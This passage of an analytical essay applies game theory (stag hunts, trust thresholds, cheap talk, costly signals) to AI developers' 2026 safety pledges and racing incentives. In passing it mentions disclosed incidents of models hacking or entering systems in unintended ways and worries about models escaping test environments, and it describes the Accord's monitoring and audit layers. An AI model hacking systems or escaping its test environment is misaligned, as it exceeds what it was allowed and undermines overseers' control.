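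The same payoffs determine how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Holding back loses it 2 if the rival accelerates and gains it c − 2 if the rival doesn't, so it needs to put the chance of the rival holding back above 2/c. That threshold is 2/3 when c is 3 and 1/10 when c is 20. Abraham and colleagues conclude from their model that the incentives will favour acceleration until countries have coordination mechanisms based on common knowledge of the risks, rather than just each country's private fear of them.

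*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, frames the argument in terms of the probability of doom, in response to the commentator Hunter Ash, who holds that restraint can't work unless that probability is "well north of 50%". Let W be the value of winning with a controllable AI, D the size of the loss if the winner loses control, and q the probability that the winner loses control. If everyone else holds back, the expected payoff from building alone is (1 − q)W − qD, compared with 0 for holding back too. If D is nine times W, building alone stops being attractive at q = 10%. If D is 99 times W, it stops being attractive at q = 1%.

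The essay concludes that an agreement is then feasible, but only barely at q = 10%. It treats losing as exactly as bad as winning is good, so the necessary trust is (1 − q)W/(qD). If doom is nine times as bad as losing, that is 100% when q is 10%, 81% when q is 12% and 44% when q is 20%. When q is just above 10%, the game is technically a stag hunt, but a small doubt about the rival is enough to start a race.

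Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think countries are nowhere near that point. They start from the assumption behind most calls to race, that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task) would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, and losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it. In their example, with payoffs ordered as their argument requires, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

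In some versions of the game, trust isn't needed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one that wins after pausing has no chance of causing one. A country that pauses may still win, so pausing lowers the risk even if the other country races. Winning is worth 1 and catastrophe −C. For two evenly matched countries, with losing worth 0 and moderate uncertainty about who would win, the paper's formulas make the race inevitable if C is below 0.76. Between 0.76 and 2.16 the countries are in a stag hunt, and above 2.16 each pauses whatever the other does.

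All of these models concern states, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, while safety research advances at its own pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms that are level with each other pause if they are slightly past the safe point, but race if they are far past it. This is because the model assumes that risk rises more slowly the further ahead they go, so another step adds little danger by then. Patient firms are more likely to pause, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

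Firms can be in a stag hunt even if they care only about profit. Whether AI developers are in one depends largely on how their leaders see the risk, and there are reasons to think they underweight it. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. An executive who expects superintelligence to bring a much longer life may value winning enormously. And a developer that thinks itself more competent than its rivals will estimate a lower risk from its own AI than from theirs, which makes racing look safer and losing look worse.

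An experiment also suggests that people respond less to the size of a risk than the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up 338 people who chose between safe and unsafe development each round. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but each one added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often people chose the unsafe option, but an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round by a factor of about 1.8.

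That is how people would behave in a stag hunt. The researchers had planned to compare risk levels, but they found the response to opponents by exploring the data afterwards. Despite the paper's title, the evidence that players took more risks when behind is weaker, because its statistical significance depended on which variables the analysis included. Each player's risks endangered only that player, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when one player's recklessness endangers both.

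### Whether caution can pay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can earn rewards that lead its rivals to follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

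Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, a careful lab takes recruits and customers worth t from a fast rival. If both labs are careful, neither takes any from the other, so each still gets 4. If only one is careful, it gets t and the fast lab gets 5 − t. When t is below 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. When t is between 1 and 2, it is a stag hunt, and at t = 1.5 each lab needs to be only 50% sure that the other will be careful. When t is above 2, each lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so shared expectations no longer matter.

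The rewards don't have to be large if they keep coming. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let countries earn returns in every round until someone succeeds. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of success and the gain from getting ahead exceeds the cost of catastrophe by 1, which would ordinarily create a prisoner's dilemma. Joint care is still an equilibrium if it earns just over 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. Conversely, if the cost of catastrophe exceeds the gain by 1 but accelerating alone earns over 0.11 more per round than care, joint care is no longer an equilibrium.

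The answer therefore depends largely on whether current revenue gives developers a reason to be cautious, and the evidence that it does is thin. Most of it is Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in Anthropic's reputation for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Recruits and customers can also reward only the caution they can see. A published safety framework may win them over, but three extra weeks of testing probably won't, even if the testing costs far more.

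Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also says that the race to the top works best for the leading company, although being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His proposals for legislation suggest that he doesn't expect reputation to be enough. The argument is most convincing for visible practices that require little sacrifice, where t could plausibly exceed the temptation. It is much less convincing for holding back a finished model, since a company that does so may lose its lead.

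### Six firms instead of two

Six companies signed the 2026 Accord. Suppose they have the stag hunt payoffs, and being careful is a firm's better choice only if all five others are careful too. The firm then has to be at least 2/3 sure that all five will be. If it thinks they decide independently and are equally likely to be careful, it must put that probability at about 0.92 for each, since 0.92 to the fifth power is about 2/3. A probability of 0.8 would be more than enough with a single rival, but with five it gives only a 33% chance that all of them will be careful.

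One unreliable firm can ruin the arrangement for the rest. If a signatory thinks one company is only 60% likely to keep its word, it should race even if it is certain that the other four will keep theirs. As in the two-lab case, each firm also has to consider whether the others' confidence has reached 0.92, but now it has to consider five other firms instead of one.

The assumption of independence probably makes this estimate too pessimistic. The six developers face the same government and many of the same investors, and they watch one another. If all five others would respond in the same way to a shared event, such as a joint signing, the chance that all of them are careful could be as high as the chance that a given one is, and trust of 2/3 in each would be enough. If restraint were still worthwhile with one of the five racing, trust of about 0.77 in each would be enough, even if they decided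 independently.

### Developers outside the pledges

The calculation changes again if developers outside the Accord can catch up. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if one outside developer is also careful, and a signatory thinks there is a 50% chance of that. Even if the six signatories trust each other completely, this signatory can be only 50% confident that restraint is worthwhile. That is below the 2/3 it needs, so it races.

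The further behind an outsider is, the less it matters, but the harder it may be to persuade. Roussel and colleagues model a leader that has a 73% chance of winning if both countries behave alike. With the same moderate uncertainty as before, the leader will pause whatever its rival does once C reaches 0.70. The country behind won't pause until C reaches 1.57, about twice the value needed if the two were level. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the other country races to overtake it.

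Chinese developers are the outsiders that American companies and officials mention most. Axios reports a fear that an American slowdown would give the lead to China, where open-weight models are catching up. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it afterwards. A company can build on such a model without having made any commitments.

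Fast followers make restraint harder, but they can also reduce the temptation to race, because being first is worth less if others can easily copy the leader. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage to coming second would change their game. However, a slow-moving frontier is easier to reach, so a successful slowdown would tend to attract late entrants and bring existing followers closer.

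Some outsiders may reject the insiders' rules altogether. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's proposal that leading companies, with help from the US government, agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Gomez said that a small group of commercially aligned companies cannot write the rules for such a consequential technology. Cohere had signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul text. A developer that sees a rule as a way for its competitors to stay ahead is unlikely to feel that it ought to follow the rule, which would then lack one of the two expectations that Bicchieri thinks a social norm needs.

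Amodei thinks the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his earlier essay, proposes slowing down without giving up that lead. It argues that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. It also calls for trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He says a smaller slowdown "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

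Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. For comparison, the group estimates that one measure Amodei recommends, having developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

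The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. If a year or two is enough and the lead is that long, the leading American companies could do most of what is needed among themselves, and the outcome would depend on what they expect of one another. If it takes many years, the companies would still have reason to race once the lead runs out, even if they trusted one another completely.

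The answer also depends on what a pledge demands. Outside evaluation and testing before release probably delay a developer by weeks, which the signatories could tolerate even if nobody else followed. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep it below their risk thresholds, and that promise has no time limit. A company that held back for long enough would need to trust developers in China and elsewhere as well as its fellow signatories.

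## What a public pledge makes common knowledge

A handful of competitors can start a new safety practice if each is fairly sure the others will take part, and a single public event can give them that confidence if they all understand it the same way. The AI industry had three public events of this kind in 2026. Employees of the leading companies published a joint statement in July, the heads of four developers endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, and six companies signed the 2026 Accord on 29 September. Everyone in the industry could see all three, but how much the companies learned about one another depends on whether they interpreted the words the same way.

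### Public events and hidden opinions

Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that coronations, rallies and other public ceremonies help people coordinate because everyone present can see everyone else taking part. He noticed that meeting places are often circular, so each person can see that the others are paying attention. He explained Super Bowl advertising similarly. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 game, and a new kind of computer is a better buy if many other people buy it too. Viewers learned about the computer and also knew that millions of others had just learned about it. If Apple had instead sent leaflets to the same number of homes, people would have learned about the computer without knowing that so many others had too.

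Suppose the six signatories of the Accord had phoned each other instead of meeting. Fifteen calls would cover every pair, and each company would then know what the other five had promised it. But Google wouldn't know what Meta had told OpenAI, or whether OpenAI believed it. In a stag hunt Google needs to know this, because Meta and OpenAI will be careful only if they also trust each other. If the companies made more calls to report on the first ones, those calls would need confirming too, and so on without end, as in the email game. A joint signing avoids this problem. Basu describes the technology leaders crowded around one White House table, an arrangement close to Chwe's circle.

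Public events can also reveal opinions that people have been hiding. People sometimes misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. His *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) uses the idea to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of communism's opponents. People who disliked the regime heard few others complain, so they thought few others disliked it.

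Ten researchers at a lab might all privately want a way to slow AI development. One will say so whatever the others do. A second will speak up once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second researcher waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first ever speaks. The other nine go on thinking that their view is rare, even though nobody's preference has changed.

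A petition can get round this if the organisers collect signatures before they publish any, since nobody then has to speak up first.

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July by employees of the leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. A copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. With so many names on the first day, the organisers had probably collected most of them in advance. The total later reached 1,386.

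Some signers hoped for the effect that Chwe describes. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish common knowledge that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, thought coordination would become possible once people at labs in the United States and China could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

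It is hard to tell how much hidden opinion the statement revealed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it was strong evidence of more support than people had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project revised his published forecasts, largely because of it. Both follow the industry closely, so their surprise is some evidence that the statement revealed hidden support. But Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios, so its staff had little reason to hide that view. The statement may have revealed more at the other companies. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers (267) stayed anonymous, so some people presumably still saw a risk in speaking openly.

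The signatures also don't show what most employees think. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of 28 July. Neel Nanda, a Google researcher who signed, was glad to see "consensus across labs". Many senior people at rival companies did agree, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The other 96% of employees may agree, disagree or have no view.

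The signers also wanted different things. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Both could sign because the request was only for the option of slowing down. Wildeford said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. After 28 July, it was common knowledge that hundreds of people at rival labs wanted the means to slow down together, but it was not common knowledge that they would agree on when to do so.

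The statement may also have publicised a less helpful belief, because its signers agreed that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A reader at Google could conclude that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI would like everyone to slow down, but that few of them expect their own employer to go first. In Bicchieri's terms, the statement strengthened the normative expectation, the belief that others think companies ought to be careful. It did little to strengthen the empirical expectation that companies will be careful, and may have weakened it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, but neither promised in it to do anything differently.

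### Nine hours in September

The September endorsements came from people who could change what a company did. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the timeline. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. on 12 September. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company xAI had been conspicuously missing from the July statement, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m.

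All four were responding in public to the same essay, and each could read the earlier replies. By the evening, each knew that all four had endorsed pacing, and that the others knew it too. If the endorsements were sincere, a chief executive who had assumed that rivals would dismiss any talk of slowing down now had less reason to think so.

They agreed on much less when it came to what a company should do. The clearest exception was embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would "do the same", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

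Musk and Hassabis had other plans in mind. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk reshared an interview in which he had proposed that competitors review one another's models before release. Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body and said the details still needed working out. Altman and Amodei also differed about how to begin. Amodei thought legal obstacles meant that some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman wrote the next day that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start giving the public confidence in their safety.

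So a developer trying to predict its rivals' behaviour learned that two of them intended to give evaluators access, and that all four leaders had used the word "pace". Nobody had said how much they would slow down or when they would start.

### The text of the Accord

The 2026 Accord gave six companies a new common text. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Mark Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support for it.

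The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the pledge at length. The dates come from a meeting, reported by CNA, between the signatories and Trump's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company promises | Date agreed on 3 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; make sure models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
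| Internal team | Check that the controls work and see that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors oversee the controls and receive the teams' and auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

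The signing brought in Meta and Nvidia, which do not appear in Berkowitz's timeline for 12 September. It also made it common knowledge that all six companies accepted in principle outside audits of their safety controls. However, none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop or release a model, so anyone who had read the September posts as the start of an agreement to slow down could see that the text signed later that month did not contain one.

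The people involved disagreed publicly about whether the Accord was enough. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Basu reports that he treated this as achieving the goal.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several technology leaders who attended the meeting but didn't sign: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Everyone knows that they didn't sign, but not why. Nadella is the most puzzling case, because on 13 September he had publicly backed independent auditors and efforts to make the proposals "more than just talk". Microsoft may have found the Accord too weak, too strong or not meant for companies like itself, and a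 rival deciding what to expect from Microsoft can't tell which.

The accord's text doesn't make clear who should follow it. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the text refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models. That could mean only the few companies that train such models, or also the many that just deploy them.

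The December dates made the Accord easier to check, because on 1 January 2027 anyone can ask each signatory a yes-or-no question: whether it has hired an auditor. But in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the January board meetings.

### What the words leave open

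"Pace" has acquired several meanings since July. Amodei wrote that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. He meant that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the word for controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. It describes four ways for a government to do this:

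- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models;
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers (say 70%) and for safety research that companies publish (say 25%);
- a rule that only models trained at least, say, nine months ago may help with AI research;
- a cap on each company's risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Grace Atwood, a July signer from Anthropic, offered another reading. She wrote that slowing down meant turning more of the industry's capabilities towards safety research, not lowering the pace of research and development.

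Suppose a lab holds back a finished model for a month while outside evaluators check its safeguards, and meanwhile uses half its computers to train the next one. This is pacing as Amodei describes it, but not under the second proposal, whose minimum shares would leave only 5% of the lab's computing power for other work. A rival judging by those shares would think the lab had broken its word and might speed up in response, even though the lab had done what it thought it had promised. Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer, commented when signing the July statement that the idea of pacing needed much more clarity.

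The phrase "robust internal controls" is just as open to interpretation. The Accord lists the areas in which companies should monitor their models, but it sets no capability level at which they must act and no measure of how well the controls should work. The minimum standards due in January are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own.

The promise that models won't hack or enter systems in unintended ways is more definite. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed, so they may have been promising only to try to prevent more of them. Still, a break-in usually leaves a victim who can complain, and everyone would recognise the complaint as relevant.

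"Independent" applies to both the auditor and the board committee. The word has a fairly settled meaning for directors, because US stock exchanges require listed companies to have directors without material ties to management. It has no comparably established meaning for AI auditors. One company might hire a firm that reads its documents once a year, while another gives a team of researchers a desk and a staff login, and both could call the arrangement an independent audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Laws may eventually provide a standard. Crowell & Moring compares the Accord's audit clause with new California legislation that creates a process for validating AI auditors.

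The Seoul text is more demanding on this point because it requires each company to state the level of risk at which it would act. Companies have set very different thresholds, as those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind for biological weapons show. A published threshold still lets a rival predict what the company will do if it keeps its word, but that prediction may be discouraging. If company A's threshold is lower than company B's, there will be a period when A has promised to hold back and B has not. The clearer B's policy is, the more confident A will be that B is going ahead. Precise thresholds therefore help companies act together only if they are roughly the same.

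### Lines that people can find

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People expected others to think of the station, though it had no great advantage as a meeting place. Such an answer is now called a focal point.

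Schelling thought the simplicity of the rule "no gas" helped to keep poison gas off the battlefields of the Second World War. Two enemies can arrive at that rule without discussing it, but if the rule allowed some gas, they might disagree about how much, where and against whom.

"No release until an outside evaluator has reported" resembles the first rule, and "adequate time" resembles the second. Suppose A thinks six weeks of testing is adequate and B thinks eight is. A tests for six weeks and believes it has kept the agreement. B thinks A tested too little and cuts its own tests to five weeks. Now A thinks B has broken the agreement, and both have a reason to test even less.

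Shin and Williamson show that a convention about how much to do can respond only to common knowledge. This limits conventions about how much to slow down, because much of what a lab knows about the danger of its unreleased models is private. Their result implies that labs could not sustain a convention of slowing a little more whenever each privately sees a little more danger. Labs could sustain a convention with a few definite steps if they trusted one another enough.

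Precise lines may be in the wrong place. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta who signed the July statement, warned against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risk and stifle innovation. The AI Futures Project likes its own proposals for shares of computing power and the nine-month rule because they are easy to measure, but regards them as imperfect proxies for danger. It would ideally use the cap on risk, though that would depend on assessors' judgement and be easier for a government to abuse or mismanage. Companies may have to choose between a line they can all identify and one that better tracks the risk they are worried about.

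The December dates have some of the advantages of a focal point. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" is a single act that each company can expect the others to understand. But it is precise only about the hiring, so all six companies could meet the deadline with audits that have little in common.

### The case for starting vague

A vague text can attract people who would not sign a precise one. Mowshowitz wrote that part of the July statement was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought this was correct, because there was a trade-off between saying more and attracting more signatures. Zuckerberg similarly defended the Accord as something "that the whole industry could come to".

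Readers learn less from each signature on a vague statement. Suppose half the researchers at a lab want to slow down now and half don't. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second would sign a vague statement, 75% of the lab signs, but only 60% of the signers want to slow down now (0.45 out of 0.75). If a sharper statement attracts 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, only 35% of the lab signs, but 86% of the signers want to slow down now (0.30 out of 0.35). The vague statement is better for reducing the fear of speaking that Kuran described, because it shows that nobody need be afraid, while the sharper one is better for showing colleagues what the signers would support.

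Mowshowitz quotes a harsher complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Soares thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean problems such as models escaping from their test environments, while many signers meant the possible destruction of humanity. If so, the statement could make people more confident that they agreed when they did not.

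A vague pledge is easier to defend if it later becomes more specific. The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and they took about nine weeks to add dates to a text that had none. Altman hoped that companies would learn from OpenAI's approaches to safety, propose their own and move towards shared standards. If the first company to hire an auditor publishes the terms, people will start to take "independent external auditor" to mean something like those terms, and a company with a much weaker arrangement will have to explain why.

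But practice can also settle on the weakest version that anyone gets away with. The companies did not agree in December on how robust the controls should be, so the easy part has come first. Company lawyers may also discourage the conversations through which the signatories would learn what they had agreed to, because of antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and thinks the promise to meet regularly on standards may raise antitrust concerns too.

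### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have mostly made their promises elsewhere. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul text at the summit, although the organisers had approached others beforehand, according to Singer. Two of the four companies that joined later, 01.AI and MiniMax, are Chinese. None of the three is among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025, so rivals could not find their thresholds in that comparison.

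The seventeen signatories of China's own AI Safety Commitments promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can and can't do, but they did not adopt the Seoul text's red lines. Singer suggests the red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show it was embracing AI.

The same sentence may also mean something different in China. A think tank under the industry ministry announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work on them. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance formed a basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might reasonably read the commitments as a preview of what the state will require. American developers who assume the commitments are as optional as their own pledges may expect too little of their Chinese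 rivals.

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published an AI safety framework with red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines as early warnings. The framework gives Chinese and American researchers some shared vocabulary, but it doesn't commit DeepSeek or any other commercial developer to stop at a given point.

The events of 2026 did little to bring the two groups together. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt, and no Chinese company signed the Accord. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at about the time he announced the Accord (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). DeepSeek and OpenAI have therefore promised some of the same things, but on separate occasions and to separate audiences. Each can read the other's promise, much as Fred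 and Barney each got an email from Betty, but neither has much reason to think the other is counting on it to keep its promise.

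## Whether a promise without a penalty changes what rivals expect

Two developers could agree on exactly what a pledge means and still not believe each other. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to the software blog Tech Trenches, OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every other leading lab to make the same commitment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits. A company that meant every word would gladly publish such a proposal, but so would a company that planned to race and hoped its rivals would slow down.

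### Two tests for a promise

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. Cheap talk can still be worth believing. A friend who texts that she will wait at the north exit has no reason to lie, because she wants you to find her. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin describe two properties that make such a message credible:

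- It is self-committing if the sender would want to keep it once the listener believed it.
- It is self-signalling if the sender would want the listener to believe it only if the sender meant to keep it.

The friend's text passes both tests. Now suppose lab B promises lab A that it will be careful, with the stag hunt payoffs. If A believes the promise, A will be careful too, and B will then get 4 if it keeps the promise and 3 if it breaks it, so the promise is self-committing. In the prisoner's dilemma it isn't, because B would get 5 by breaking it, so A should ignore it.

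Even in the stag hunt, the promise isn't self-signalling, because B wants A to believe it whether or not B plans to keep it. If B has decided to go fast, it gets 3 when A is careful and only 2 when A is fast. A therefore learns from the promise only that B would like A to be careful, which A already knew. Robert Aumann made this argument in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), using payoffs that require each player to be 7/8 sure that the other will cooperate.

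If B expects A to believe the promise, B does better by keeping it than by breaking it. B would still plan to race only if it could no longer change course, or if it was less than 2/3 sure that the promise would work. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would often lead the hunters to cooperate anyway.

How much a promise should change A's expectation of B depends on what share of labs that plan to race would also make it. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to be careful or fast, and every careful lab would make the promise. If a share r of fast labs would make it too, then A's probability that B will be careful becomes 1/(1 + r) after B promises. With r = 1, which is Aumann's case, the probability stays at 1/2. With r = 1/2, it rises to 2/3, just enough for A to be careful. So a promise with no penalty could start cooperation if half the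 labs that planned to race were unwilling to lie.

### Experiments with non-binding promises

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had people play a version of the stag hunt over many rounds with changing, anonymous partners. The safe choice earned a player 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise, so it was only worth making if a player was at least 80% sure their partner would make it too. In some sessions, one or both players could first make a non-binding announcement of their intended choice.

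| Who could make an announcement | Pairs where both took the risk, in the later rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0% |
| One player | 53% |
| Both players | 91% |

That is a very large effect for messages that carried no penalty, but it doesn't refute Aumann, because a player who planned to take the safe 800 points had nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

Charness (2000) tested the argument more directly in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. In this game, as in Aumann's, players who chose the safe option still did better if their partner took the risk. One player in each pair sent a message about their own choice. Most pairs reached the outcome that was best for both when the sender wrote the message before choosing, but far fewer did when the sender chose first, although the partner couldn't see the choice in either case.

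If Aumann's argument fully explained the results, the messages in the first group should have been worthless too. A likely explanation is that someone who hasn't decided yet can persuade themselves to cooperate, because they expect their partner to believe the message and will benefit from keeping their word if the partner does. Someone who has already made the safe choice can only report it or lie about it.

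Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) found more support for Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* They let both players send messages and compared a game like the one Cooper and colleagues used with a game like Aumann's. Without messages, players settled on the safe option. Messages made much more difference in the first game than in the second, where agreements to take the risk were fragile.

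So talk can help even where Aumann argued it shouldn't, but not reliably. The two later experiments differ in who could speak, among other things, so it is hard to say why one had much more encouraging results than the other.

### From experiments to companies

Charness's reversal of the order is worrying for AI pledges, because a company often makes its plans long before its chief executive makes a promise. A week after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three days later. This broke no pledge, because Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models. But work on the release had presumably begun well before the essay, and a rival trying to judge what "pace" meant in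 practice could reasonably have given more weight to the release than to the essay.

The players in these experiments also spoke only to each other. Developers address customers, staff, governments and investors at the same time as their rivals, and any of these other audiences may reward a promise that rivals ignore. Amodei's September essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst, told TheWrap that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for its credibility on safety, and that an essay like this one strengthened that credibility. A company that secretly planned to race would have had the same reason to publish it, which pushes r towards 1.

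Many people dislike lying to a stranger, even for money, which is probably part of why talk works in experiments. It's less clear who would feel that reluctance in a large company. A chief executive may sign a pledge sincerely, but two years later a manager who never signed it may decide whether to cut a test short.

In other ways, companies may be more trustworthy than the players. They deal with the same rivals for years, so they have a reputation to lose, and they employ thousands of people who might expose a lie. These checks work best against a flagrant lie about something definite, and much less well when a promise is so vague that a company can interpret it generously and count it as kept.

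### Signals that cost something

If words prove little, B could instead send a costly signal, an act that reveals intentions because a party without those intentions would not find it worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) made the idea famous with the example of education, which can show employers that a worker is able even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that less able workers find it harder to get.

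In the stag hunt, each lab gets 2 if both race. Suppose B first gives up k of its payoff to make a gesture that convinces A to be careful. If B then races, it ends up with 3 − k, which is less than 2 whenever k is more than 1. If B is careful, it ends up with 4 − k, which is more than 2 as long as k is less than 2. A gesture with k between 1 and 2 therefore benefits B only if B intends to be careful, and A can work this out.

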